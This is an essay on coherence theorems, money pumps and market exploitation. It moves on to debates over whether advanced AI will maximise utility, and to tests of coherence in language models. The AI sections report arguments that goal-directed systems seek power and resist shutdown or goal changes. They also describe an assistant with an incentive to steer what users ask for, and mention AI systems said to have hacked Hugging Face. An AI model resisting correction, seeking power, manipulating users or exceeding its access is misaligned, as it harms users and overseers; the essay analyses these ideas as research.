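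The review also argues that false beliefs do more harm than incoherent ones. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1 per cent sure that it does is coherent. A similar belief in the South African government delayed treatment and, by one estimate, led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1 per cent sure that it does not is incoherent, but would have made much better decisions. A bookie could sell her a pair of tickets for $1.009, one on each claim and each paying $1 if its claim is true, and would gain less than a cent.

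Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) compared coherence with accuracy directly by asking 125 academics, mostly economists, about screening for prostate cancer. The respondents whose probability estimates were most consistent under Bayes' rule were no more accurate than the others, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The study is weaker evidence on whether incoherence harms decisions, because the men's beliefs did not explain who had taken the test. If beliefs had no effect on that decision, incoherent beliefs could not have made it worse.

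*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) describes online auctions that give better evidence of a cost. Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions on eBay and varied the shipping charge. Their revenue was $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14 with a $3.99 shipping charge, including the charge. Buyers therefore paid $2.60 more when part of the price was called shipping. Some of them may not have noticed the charge, but in 76 later auctions of iPods, each extra dollar of shipping still raised revenue by about 66 cents when the seller displayed the charge at the top of the page.

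Real money pumps are harder to find. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online discussion, offers as candidates habitual gamblers and workers who take out an expensive loan before payday every month for years. If such a worker spent a little less for a few months, she could have her money two weeks earlier from then on without paying any more fees. Some contributors replied that gamblers are buying excitement, and that the borrower may care much more about today than about next month. Another suggested that pumps are rare because they are unprofitable, since the exploiter has to spend time and effort finding a cycle in somebody's preferences, and the victim may change her mind after a few rounds.

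### When competition protects people

An exploiter also has to keep his competitors away. Laibson imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save her life, and would pay $10 million for one. If many sellers compete, she pays the same as everyone else, and her mistake costs her almost nothing. But if she believes that only one farm's apples will save her, and the farmer knows this, he can charge her a fortune.

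His main example is a consumer whose preferences change over time. Each day she gives that day's consumption full weight and all later consumption half weight. On day 1 she judges a plan by

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes on the three days. On day 2 she judges the rest of the plan by ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. On day 1 she therefore wants equal amounts on days 2 and 3, but when day 2 comes she wants twice as much on that day as on the next. She is naive and doesn't foresee the change.

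She starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. A trader offers her a new plan on day 1 and another on day 2:

| | One trader with no competitors | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A trader with no competitors offers the consumer plans that are only just good enough for her to accept. She ends up with less on every day, and he keeps about a third of a unit. Competition forces traders to offer better terms until she can exchange a unit on one day for a unit on another. She then moves some consumption from day 2 to day 3 and back, and loses nothing. A consumer who foresaw the second trade would be safe even without competition.

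Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version. Consumers can have any beliefs about their own future behaviour and any time-separable preferences, meaning that the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on another day's. In competitive equilibrium, no such consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with.

Transaction costs weaken this protection. If each trade costs the naive consumer 0.05 units, she pays 0.1 units to move her consumption and then move it back, and ends up with less to consume on every day. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour.

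Even free trade with many competitors can leave a consumer worse off by her own standards. In another of Laibson's examples, she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, and this time she foresees everything. She ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6 units, so nobody has taken anything from her, but on each day she would have preferred the original plan. She trades because she can't trust herself to keep to that plan. If she did nothing on day 1, then on day 2 she would divide the remaining 3.5 units into 2.33 and 1.17, which on day 1 she likes even less than 3, 2 and 1. She needs a way to bind herself, such as a contract she cannot undo on day 2.

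Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, consider people who make a different mistake. Before buying a lottery, they look at one person who has already bought it and buy if that person did well. Suppose a lottery pays $1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses its owner $20. The average result is a loss of $1.10, but nine out of ten of these people will see an owner who won and buy the lottery. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in an asset with no value of its own.

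Laibson and Yariv's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers a different mistake. It applies to naive consumers, who mispredict what they will want tomorrow but know what they are buying, and competing sellers can offer it to them at a fair price. A person who copies lucky speculators misjudges the asset itself, and may lose her money even if she buys at the same price as everyone else.

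Competition may also fail to correct mistakes that bring firms revenue. Laibson illustrates this with a model of hidden bank fees from his work with Xavier Gabaix. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers are careless and pay $90 in fees they did not expect, while the rest avoid the fees through effort they consider as bad as losing $20. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $55, at which the bank breaks even. Careless customers then pay $145, while careful ones give up the equivalent of $75, including their effort. A rival that charged $100 and no fees would attract nobody, because careless customers believe they are paying only $55, and any who learned about the fees would do better to stay and avoid them. No bank therefore gains by teaching its rivals' customers about fees.

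### Animals that seem to choose in a circle

Natural selection punishes bad choices more harshly than any dealer, yet it can favour choices that look intransitive. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) of an animal trying to survive the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit in each period, and dies if it runs out. There are three places where it might feed:

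| Patch | Chance of finding 2 units | Chance that a predator kills it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.00001 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.00001 |

If its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Arkes and colleagues conclude that an animal that always chose transitively would be less likely to survive.

The pattern makes sense if each pair of patches remains available for the rest of the winter. C is better than B because it offers more food for the same danger. With A and C available, the animal can stay at A, the safe patch, until its reserves run low, because C will quickly restore them. With no limit on its reserves, an animal that started with 15 units and always fed at C would have about one chance in 14 million of ever starving, compared with about 5 per cent at B. An animal that has only A and B must therefore start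 using B much earlier.

Choosing A with C in reserve is different from choosing A with only B in reserve, and when the options are described this way, the preferences contain no cycle. An animal that had all three patches would never use B, so offering it all of them would not lead it in a circle. The model shows why we shouldn't infer incoherence from choices between pairs, but it doesn't show an animal gaining from being exploitable.

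### Which losses remove incoherence

According to Laibson, economists have used Dutch books in two ways to dismiss unusual preferences. Some argue that people with such preferences will go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy. Others argue that such preferences must be rare because we rarely see people trade themselves into poverty. Laibson and Yariv's theorem undermines both arguments. If competition prevents the ruinous trades, people with unusual preferences keep their money, and the absence of such trades is not evidence about people's preferences.

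Avoiding a loss also has to be worth the effort. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who holds 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. To check every pair of these 3,000 beliefs for consistency, she would have to make about 4.5 million comparisons. At one second each, that would take 156 eight-hour days, not the six years that they calculate. Even then she might miss three beliefs that conflict only when taken together. Most of the conflicts she found would never have led to a loss.

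The laboratory pumps were effective because the loss was immediate, recurred if the subject did nothing, and had an obvious cause. Ordinary losses often lack at least one of these features. No arbitrageur was there to exploit the inconsistent households in Echenique and colleagues' supermarket data. Bank customers lose money year after year, but they may never connect these losses with how they chose the account.

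Natural selection can act on a loss the animal doesn't understand, as long as the loss is frequent and serious enough to affect how many offspring the animal leaves. Arkes and colleagues give the example of male fish that watch their rivals fight in pairs. In an experiment by Grosenick, Clement and Fernald, the fish could infer that if one rival beats a second and the second beats a third, the first is stronger than the third. A fish that could not do this might attack a much stronger rival and be injured or killed. Because the fights recur throughout a fish's life and affect whether it breeds, selection strongly favors ranking rivals correctly, but that is no reason to expect the fish to be consistent about anything else.

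When losses do change an agent's behaviour, they may reduce its later losses without making it coherent. In the 1985 experiment, arbitrage cut the average cost of a reversal by 39 per cent but did not make reversals rarer. Once the remaining loss is too small for the agent to notice, or too small for a dealer to bother collecting, it no longer pushes the agent to remove the remaining inconsistency.

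## The inference from coherence to advanced AI

Some writers on AI expect advanced systems to be much more coherent than people, based on the same arguments about avoidable losses. Many of them conclude that such systems will pursue goals in ways that endanger humanity.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that a system must maximize expected utility to avoid "vulnerabilities", meaning ways of losing resources without any benefit. *Coherence theorems*, a page on the online reference work Arbital, repeats his example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Because her preferences are circular, she will waste a lot of money on taxis between the cities.

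Yudkowsky's version, which Richard Ngo quotes in summary in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), is about what people can foresee. It starts from the claim that incoherence leads to destructive or dominated behaviour. If people can easily work out that an agent will behave this way, a better alternative must be easy to compute, and strong enough optimization should find it. People should therefore be unable to predict any particular incoherence in a highly optimized agent, much as they cannot predict prices in an efficient market.

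Katja Grace's reconstruction for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, breaks the argument into steps much like these:

1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
2. Advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore maximize expected utility, at least roughly.
4. An agent that maximizes expected utility pursues goals.
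5. A highly capable agent that pursues goals is dangerous if its goals differ from ours.

The danger arises because, for most goals, an agent can usually achieve more with extra resources, and less if somebody switches it off or changes its goals.

### What the cited theorems prove

In 2023 Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers on AI had cited for the first step. He found none that proves it:

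- **Savage's theorem** derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences that obey certain axioms, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. It does not mention losses.
- **The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem** is another representation theorem, and it doesn't mention losses either.
- **Cox's theorem** shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities. It does not cover preferences.

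Dutch book arguments involve losses, but they restrict only beliefs. The complete class theorem compares whole policies, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

He also found that Omohundro's derivation was incomplete. Omohundro assumed that preferences without cycles form a complete ranking, but an agent with preferential gaps can also avoid cycles. Omohundro also left out Continuity, and his argument for Independence simplifies a 1987 paper by Green that assumes all the other axioms.

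Defenders reply that they always meant "coherence theorem" more loosely. Yudkowsky uses the term for any theorem showing that an agent has a specified kind of coherence if it avoids a specified way of harming itself. The earlier result about swap prices fits this definition, because it derives a utility function from the absence of profitable cycles. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered Thornley with a simple theorem of the same type, and argued that nobody can list every assumption when summarising mathematics in English.

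Thornley accepts that theorems of this kind exist, but objects that the argument is supposed to establish the missing assumptions rather than rely on them. Shah's theorem rules out cycles, but it assumes that the agent has a price for every swap. An argument that assumes complete preferences can't show that advanced AI systems will have them.

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing step. He wrote that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent should not object. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy of never taking something worse than an option it turned down would object. Another defender of coherence arguments has since granted that the classic theorems assume agents have certain properties, and that it isn't obvious that powerful agents must have them. This defender said a theorem about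 powerful agents would first need a mathematical definition of a powerful agent.

### The price of being coherent

Even if every incoherent agent could lose in some situation, such situations may rarely arise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Bales that behaving as an expected-utility maximizer can have significant downsides and only limited benefits.

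Choices that obey the axioms sometimes take more computation than any realistic agent could do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Camara about how long it takes to compute such choices. For certain simple classes of utility function, the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For a large class of others, no method is that fast unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. An agent with one of these harder utility functions can either break the axioms and approximate the best choices, or obey them and give up even approximately good results.

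A cook's enjoyment of each ingredient may depend on everything else in her basket. She could make her shopping perfectly consistent by always buying the cheapest basket, but she would eat badly, and avoiding incoherence is not worth that much to her.

Yudkowsky's version partly avoids this objection because it covers only incoherence that is easy to detect. It also supports a weaker conclusion, since an agent whose mistakes we cannot predict may still make them, and may not even roughly maximize expected utility. For example, no fast trader can exploit a logical inductor in the long run, but the inductor's prices may be wildly incoherent on any given day.

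### A pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the more modest claim that incoherence creates an incentive to change. An incoherent agent might correct its own preferences, its designers or its training might correct them, or more coherent agents might outcompete it.

She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if the program is actually driven by preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them inconsistently, then its own preference for money gives it a reason to change.

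Whether it does change depends on further conditions. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four for an agent that nobody else is correcting:

- It can detect the incoherence.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possible loss motivates it to become more coherent.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

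The third condition is less trivial than it looks. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. A dealer can swap its $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. The agent prefers $2 to $1, so it seems to have lost a dollar. But it was content with both swaps, so it could instead conclude that $1 is as good as $2. Grace observes that an incoherent agent could use such chains to justify any price for anything. By the same reasoning, it could justify becoming less coherent.

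She doubts that this describes how real creatures behave, and the laboratory evidence supports her. People who lost money through preference reversals lowered the prices they had put on the bets rather than deciding that the losses were acceptable.

Grace expects most corrections to be small. An agent that trades each red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one particular sequence of trades, or something unrelated to trading. Settling on one rate would make it less wasteful, and so more effective at getting what it already wanted. Likewise, a company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans would achieve more if it kept one of them. Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards pursuing goals.

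An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is coherent, so it has no such reason to change. Its owner may still want to change it. If she refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and her AI system buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have had the ball for $2 less.

Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people still have Allais's preferences after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although designers may be able to correct a machine much faster.

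### The robot that twitches

In 2018 Shah argued that we cannot infer anything about what an AI system will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. If utility can depend on the whole history of the world, including the agent's own actions, every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function.

His best-known example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let its program contain a list of random movements, such as left, right, right. For any history h and action a, define

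U(h, a) = 1 if the program produces a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 3 over three steps, and any other sequence of movements scores at most 2, so the robot maximizes U. Nobody can money-pump it, because it ignores every offer.

The definition needs a change if the robot's movements affect how long it runs. Suppose moving right at the first step would keep it running for ten steps instead of three. It could then score 0 once and 1 nine times, so following its list would no longer be best. We can prevent this by setting the score to 0 at every step after the robot first departs from the list.

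This robot would not defend itself, because if it broke down, its utility function would assign the highest score to breaking down at that moment. A robot with the goal of twitching as often as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply and prevent people from switching it off. Both robots maximize expected utility, but only the second fits the usual picture of a dangerous agent.

Shah also argues that if advanced AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous even in a world where it can predict everything exactly. Without chance, Independence and Continuity would place little constraint on the agent. The theorem would require only that the agent rank the possible histories, and such a ranking can put any history at the top.

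Shah thinks people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, but that the evidence for this has to come from how people design and train those systems. He does not infer that advanced AI will be safe.

Grace replies that incoherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on its behaviour. She compares two parked cars. The couple in the first are enjoying a chat, while the couple in the second are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. Similarly, if the twitching robot had conflicting preferences and could revise them, it might stop twitching. Shah answers that an agent with fairly simple preferences about the world is already goal-directed. In his view, Grace's argument shows what follows from having goals, but not that an intelligent system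 must have any.

Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that every object maximizes some utility function. It argues that if modelling something as an expected-utility maximizer is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. The robot's utility function only restates its list of movements, so it doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Usefulness for prediction is a reasonable test of whether something has goals, but it has to be applied to each system, and we can't use the theorems to work out in advance which systems will pass.

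The step from having goals to being dangerous also needs extra assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues, who found that agents with a wide range of utility functions tend to seek power. In one version of the result, each state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution, and a patient agent usually does best by keeping many final states within reach. Some rewards still favour twitching, but they are unusual. Whether the result applies to a real AI system therefore depends on whether the system's goals resemble typical rewards drawn this way.

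### Utility that depends only on the end

The twitching robot counts as a utility maximizer because U rewards each movement for its own sake. John Wentworth has shown that maximizing utility does restrict an agent's behavior if utility depends only on a later result.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* starts with a cache, a store of earlier results that a program keeps to avoid repeating work. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. If a cache of these numbers contains 3, 5 and 11 in a row, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell without checking the rest of the cache.

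He then describes a game with whole numbers from 0 to 99. A player has ten turns to change her number, and only the final number earns points. On each turn she can choose one of four operations:

- Double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- Halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

From 23 she can therefore reach 23, 25, 22 or 70. Let V(n, t) be the highest final score she can still reach with number n at time t. Then

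V(23, 5) = max{V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)}.

This holds however many points each final number earns. An observer can check a player's stored values for consistency without knowing what she wants.

Wentworth infers that a system whose stored values break such conditions does not maximize any utility function over final states. This inference is too strong, because adding 10 to every stored value for time 6 would break the equation without changing how the player ranks her options at time 5 or which ones she chooses. To find out whether a system acts coherently, we have to examine its choices.

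*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, does this. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- There is a fixed number of time steps.
- The agent always knows the current state of the world, and its policy specifies an action for every state at every time.
- The current state and the action together determine the next state, so nothing is left to chance.
- Only the final state has value.

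A policy is optimal if, from every state at every time, it leads to the best final state still within reach. Every policy is trivially optimal if all final states have the same value. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in that case.

A policy reveals a preference for final state X over Y if it leads to X from some point where both are within reach. If a chain of these preferences leads from every final state to every other, the policy is optimal only when all final states have equal value. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some unequal values. Wentworth and Lorell describe the condition as inconsistent preferences that link all the final states, and in their proof they count a cycle as an inconsistency.

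The proof uses the fact that if an optimal policy reveals a preference for X over Y, then X must be worth at least as much as Y. If chains lead from every final state to every other, each is worth at least as much as all the rest, so they all have the same value. Otherwise, we can group final states that have chains to each other. No cycle connects different groups, so we can rank the groups in an order that fits every revealed preference. Giving each state its group's rank as its value makes the policy optimal without making all the values equal.

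For example, in a world where the agent can move from any state to any other at each step, a policy of always staying put ends in whichever state it started in, when it could have ended in any other. The policy therefore reveals a preference for every state over every other, so it is optimal only if all states are equally valuable. The theorem involves no dealer and no trades, which supports Wentworth and Lorell's view that coherence is not really about money pumps.

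The restriction is still mild. A policy that chose in circles among 99 final states but reliably picked the hundredth whenever it was available could count as optimal for values that treat the 99 as equal. The theorem also cannot distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Suppose a woman choosing between the wedding album and the egg sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, whether or not the egg comes with an extra dollar. Any values that make her policy optimal must treat the album and both versions of the egg as equal, although she always takes the dollar when choosing between the two versions of the egg.

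Wentworth and Lorell note that the result extends to policies that are only nearly optimal. If a policy always comes within some small amount of the best result, and it chooses inconsistently between two final states, the values of those states can differ by at most that amount. These differences can add up along a chain of states, so the first and last states in a ten-link chain could differ by up to ten times that amount.

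Uncertainty is a bigger problem, because the proof fails if the agent cannot observe the whole state. Such an agent may have a reason to gather information or leave itself notes. If earlier states or actions can also carry rewards, every policy is optimal for some nontrivial rewards, so the twitching robot again counts as coherent.

### Histories and places that never recur

Wentworth and Lorell answer Shah by restricting what utility can depend on. Ngo had already asked what could justify such a restriction. He considers a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about where she is, but she may have wanted the round trip if she cares about whole histories.

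No coherence theorem requires an agent to care only about states, and Ngo argues that many sensible goals concern histories. An author might want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years, though at the end of that time there might be no record of whether anyone did. A musician might want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest.

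Ngo also points out that the traveller never returns to San Francisco in quite the same state. She is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. This matters for the toy theorem, which depends on different routes leading to the same final state. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* noted that every policy is coherent in a world where the agent can't return to an earlier state and only one path connects any two states. If the final state includes a full memory of the route, the world has this form.

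Finding an incoherence therefore requires deciding which differences between states to ignore, just as the earlier example required deciding whether the scholar could treat "A⁻ when I could have kept A" as a separate outcome. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor guide to real behaviour. He later said he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for histories, but he stood by the broad conclusion.

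Defenders can judge efficiency by the use of resources that matter to people, such as money and energy. Any system is efficient at producing some result we invent for it, but not every system uses these resources efficiently. If an AI system uses energy to go in a circle when it could have had the same effect on the world with less, it is wasteful by a standard that its competitors and owners care about. This is a good reason to expect some pressure against waste. However, a powerful system might produce so many resources that it could use them badly and still have enough.

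### Training on outcomes

By 2025, people were citing the toy theorem in online debates about whether AI systems will become more like utility maximizers. One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accused defenders of switching between two claims. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that some utility function represents an agent's behaviour. The second is that the agent maximizes utility over a restricted set of outcomes that makes it dangerous. The commenter asked why a superintelligent system should come from that restricted set.

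In 2026 a defender of the original argument answered that an agent could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn high scores. If the score depends on later results, training will penalise strategies that run in circles. It would also remove a preference for pointless twitching.

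The defender cited the example of AI systems hacking the company Hugging Face, and argued that systems with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do it. Even if that is right, the hack does not show that the systems' preferences are complete or satisfy Independence.

Another participant replied that the argument has to show both that an AI system will care about outcomes and that such a system will be dangerous if it is highly competent. Training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first claim, and this participant expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem rules out a capable system that also cares about how it acts, just as a person may want to get out of debt but also want to behave honourably along the way.

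The argument from training is stronger than the original one because it identifies a process that penalises incoherence, but it also depends more on the details of that process. Training removes inconsistencies that lower the score on the training tasks, and may leave others untouched. Designers can also change what they reward, whereas they could not change a theorem that applied to every capable agent.

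Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explore one such design for a general assistant whose reward depends on the user's current instruction. If the assistant adds up its rewards across instructions, it will have a reason to influence what the user asks for. For example, if it can earn 10 points on an easy request and 4 on a hard one, it would do better by persuading the user to make easy requests. They propose giving the assistant complete preferences among histories with the same instructions at the same times, and preferential gaps between histories where the instructions or their timing differ. It would still try to carry out each request well, but would not prefer one request to another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into AI systems at scale.

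## How coherent language models are

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Researchers can give a model the same choice thousands of times, so its coherence is easier to test than a person's or a market's. In the usual test, they ask the model which outcome it prefers in each of many pairs, then fit a utility to each outcome. They then check whether these utilities predict choices they left out of the fitting.

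*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applies this test to seven recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the remaining choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic.

A single ranking can predict most of a language model's choices and still miss a pattern in the rest. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether the inconsistencies are random noise around one ordering. If so, the choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The violations were significantly larger than noise would explain for every model and dataset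 tested. A mixture of several orderings often fitted the choices better.

A mixture of transitive orderings can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a model answers each question using one of three orderings, picked at random: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. If it picks a new ordering for every offer, a dealer can repeatedly charge it to go round the cycle. But if it keeps one ordering for a whole conversation, the dealer can't complete the cycle. With the first ordering, it will swap C for B and B for A, but not A for C.

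Whether this model has cyclic preferences also depends on how large a majority of its answers counts as a preference. With a threshold of 70 per cent, it has no preferences among the three options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that variable answers are not irrational in themselves, and that a test of transitivity needs such a threshold.

Cycles are more common in some tasks than in others. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models judged which of two long answers to a question was better. The rate of cycles was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

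### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used the same kind of test to study how coherence changes with capability. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

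They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit the answers.

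The fit improved and cycles became rarer as models became more capable. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The rate in the largest models was below 1 per cent. This is strong evidence of an overall ranking, but it does not rule out exploitation. 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 20,000 cycles. Some would be accidents of sampling, but a dealer could exploit a model with a single stable cycle.

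Critics objected that the order of the options sometimes affects the answer more than the options themselves. Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model may express indifference by always picking "A" when it has to choose. When GPT-4o was offered a car or $3,000, it picked "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 choice, and the resulting utilities predict other choices better.

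The car example fits a preferential gap as well as it fits indifference. Only a small increase, to $3,100 for example, could distinguish the two, and the increase to $10,000 is too large. The better predictions do not establish indifference either, because averaging would also remove a bias towards "A" that had nothing to do with indifference.

Critics also argued that different wording would produce different preferences. But the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated or rephrased the questions, relabelled the options, or placed the questions after long passages of computer code. These variations all ask the model what it prefers, however. A commenter on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* distinguishes asking a model which news would make it happier from asking what it would choose if its choice had an effect. The commenter thinks that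 models have reasonably consistent ethical preferences, but that the strength and probably the direction of those preferences depend on the framing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that tests of models' economic choices give different results for different prompts, models, versions and subjects.

### Completeness and risk

A prompt that allows only "A" or "B" makes a model look as if it has complete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used the consistency of a model's answers as a rough measure of completeness, and found that larger models were more decisive. But decisive answers can hide missing information. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which two models compared bundles of goods using a stated set of preferences. When those preferences left two bundles incomparable, the models almost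 never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they got every matching comparison right when the preferences did settle it. The researchers supplied these preferences, so the test does not show whether the models' own preferences have gaps.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utility of a lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. This test is substantial because the utilities are fitted to how reliably a model chooses between outcomes, and they need not match its choices between lotteries. A small average error could still hide a specific violation of Independence, such as the preferences in the Allais paradox.

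*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports a different trend in experiments from psychology and economics designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers in preference tasks, but often gave rational answers in belief tasks. Many people violate Independence, so a model could become less coherent as it becomes more human-like. Asking the models to decide rationally reduced their biases, so the results partly depend on the instructions.

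*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that the models it examines are largely coherent about the economic content of their options, but less good at ignoring features that should not matter. Their attitudes to risk vary enough to lead to different investments.

Training may produce some of the transitivity. In a common method, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores to train the language model. Each answer gets a single score, so the resulting ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if people's judgements do. Some newer methods do not assume that preferences fit a single score, but according to the survey, nobody had yet applied the standard tests of revealed preference to models trained with them.

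### Forecasts and guaranteed profits

Recent models rarely make the simplest mistakes about probability. In the English tests in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5 per cent of the time and Mistral Large 10 per cent. All five did worse when a probability should have moved steadily in one direction as some factor increased, and in 28 to 33 per cent of these comparisons it moved in the wrong direction.

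*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) expresses such mistakes as sums of money. It treats a model's forecasts as prices in a market that adjusts after every trade. A trader who moves a forecast from p to p′ receives ln p′ − ln p dollars if the event happens and ln(1−p′) − ln(1−p) dollars if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss.

Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election that one of them must win. The trader moves both forecasts to 50 per cent. She loses ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ $0.182 on the winner and gains ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ $0.223 on the loser, so she makes about $0.041 whoever wins. The bookie in the weather example made $0.20 from the same credences because he could buy and sell whole tickets at fixed prices, whereas here the prices move against the trader as she trades.

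In general, if a model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q)).

This measure is zero exactly when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 yield about one cent, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is off by 0.1, but they yield nearly six cents because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

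One study tested models available in 2024 against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, failed this check on 58 per cent of the questions from forecasting websites and 52 per cent of those based on news articles. The later results in *OptimismBench* come from different tests, so they do not show how far this failure rate has fallen.

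Paleka and colleagues also compared the profits with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, counted as 1 or 0. The correlation between the average arbitrage profit available against a forecaster and its Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Lower profits and lower Brier scores are both better, so less exploitable forecasters tended to be more accurate. A check on conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71. The check on negations had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so it was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions.

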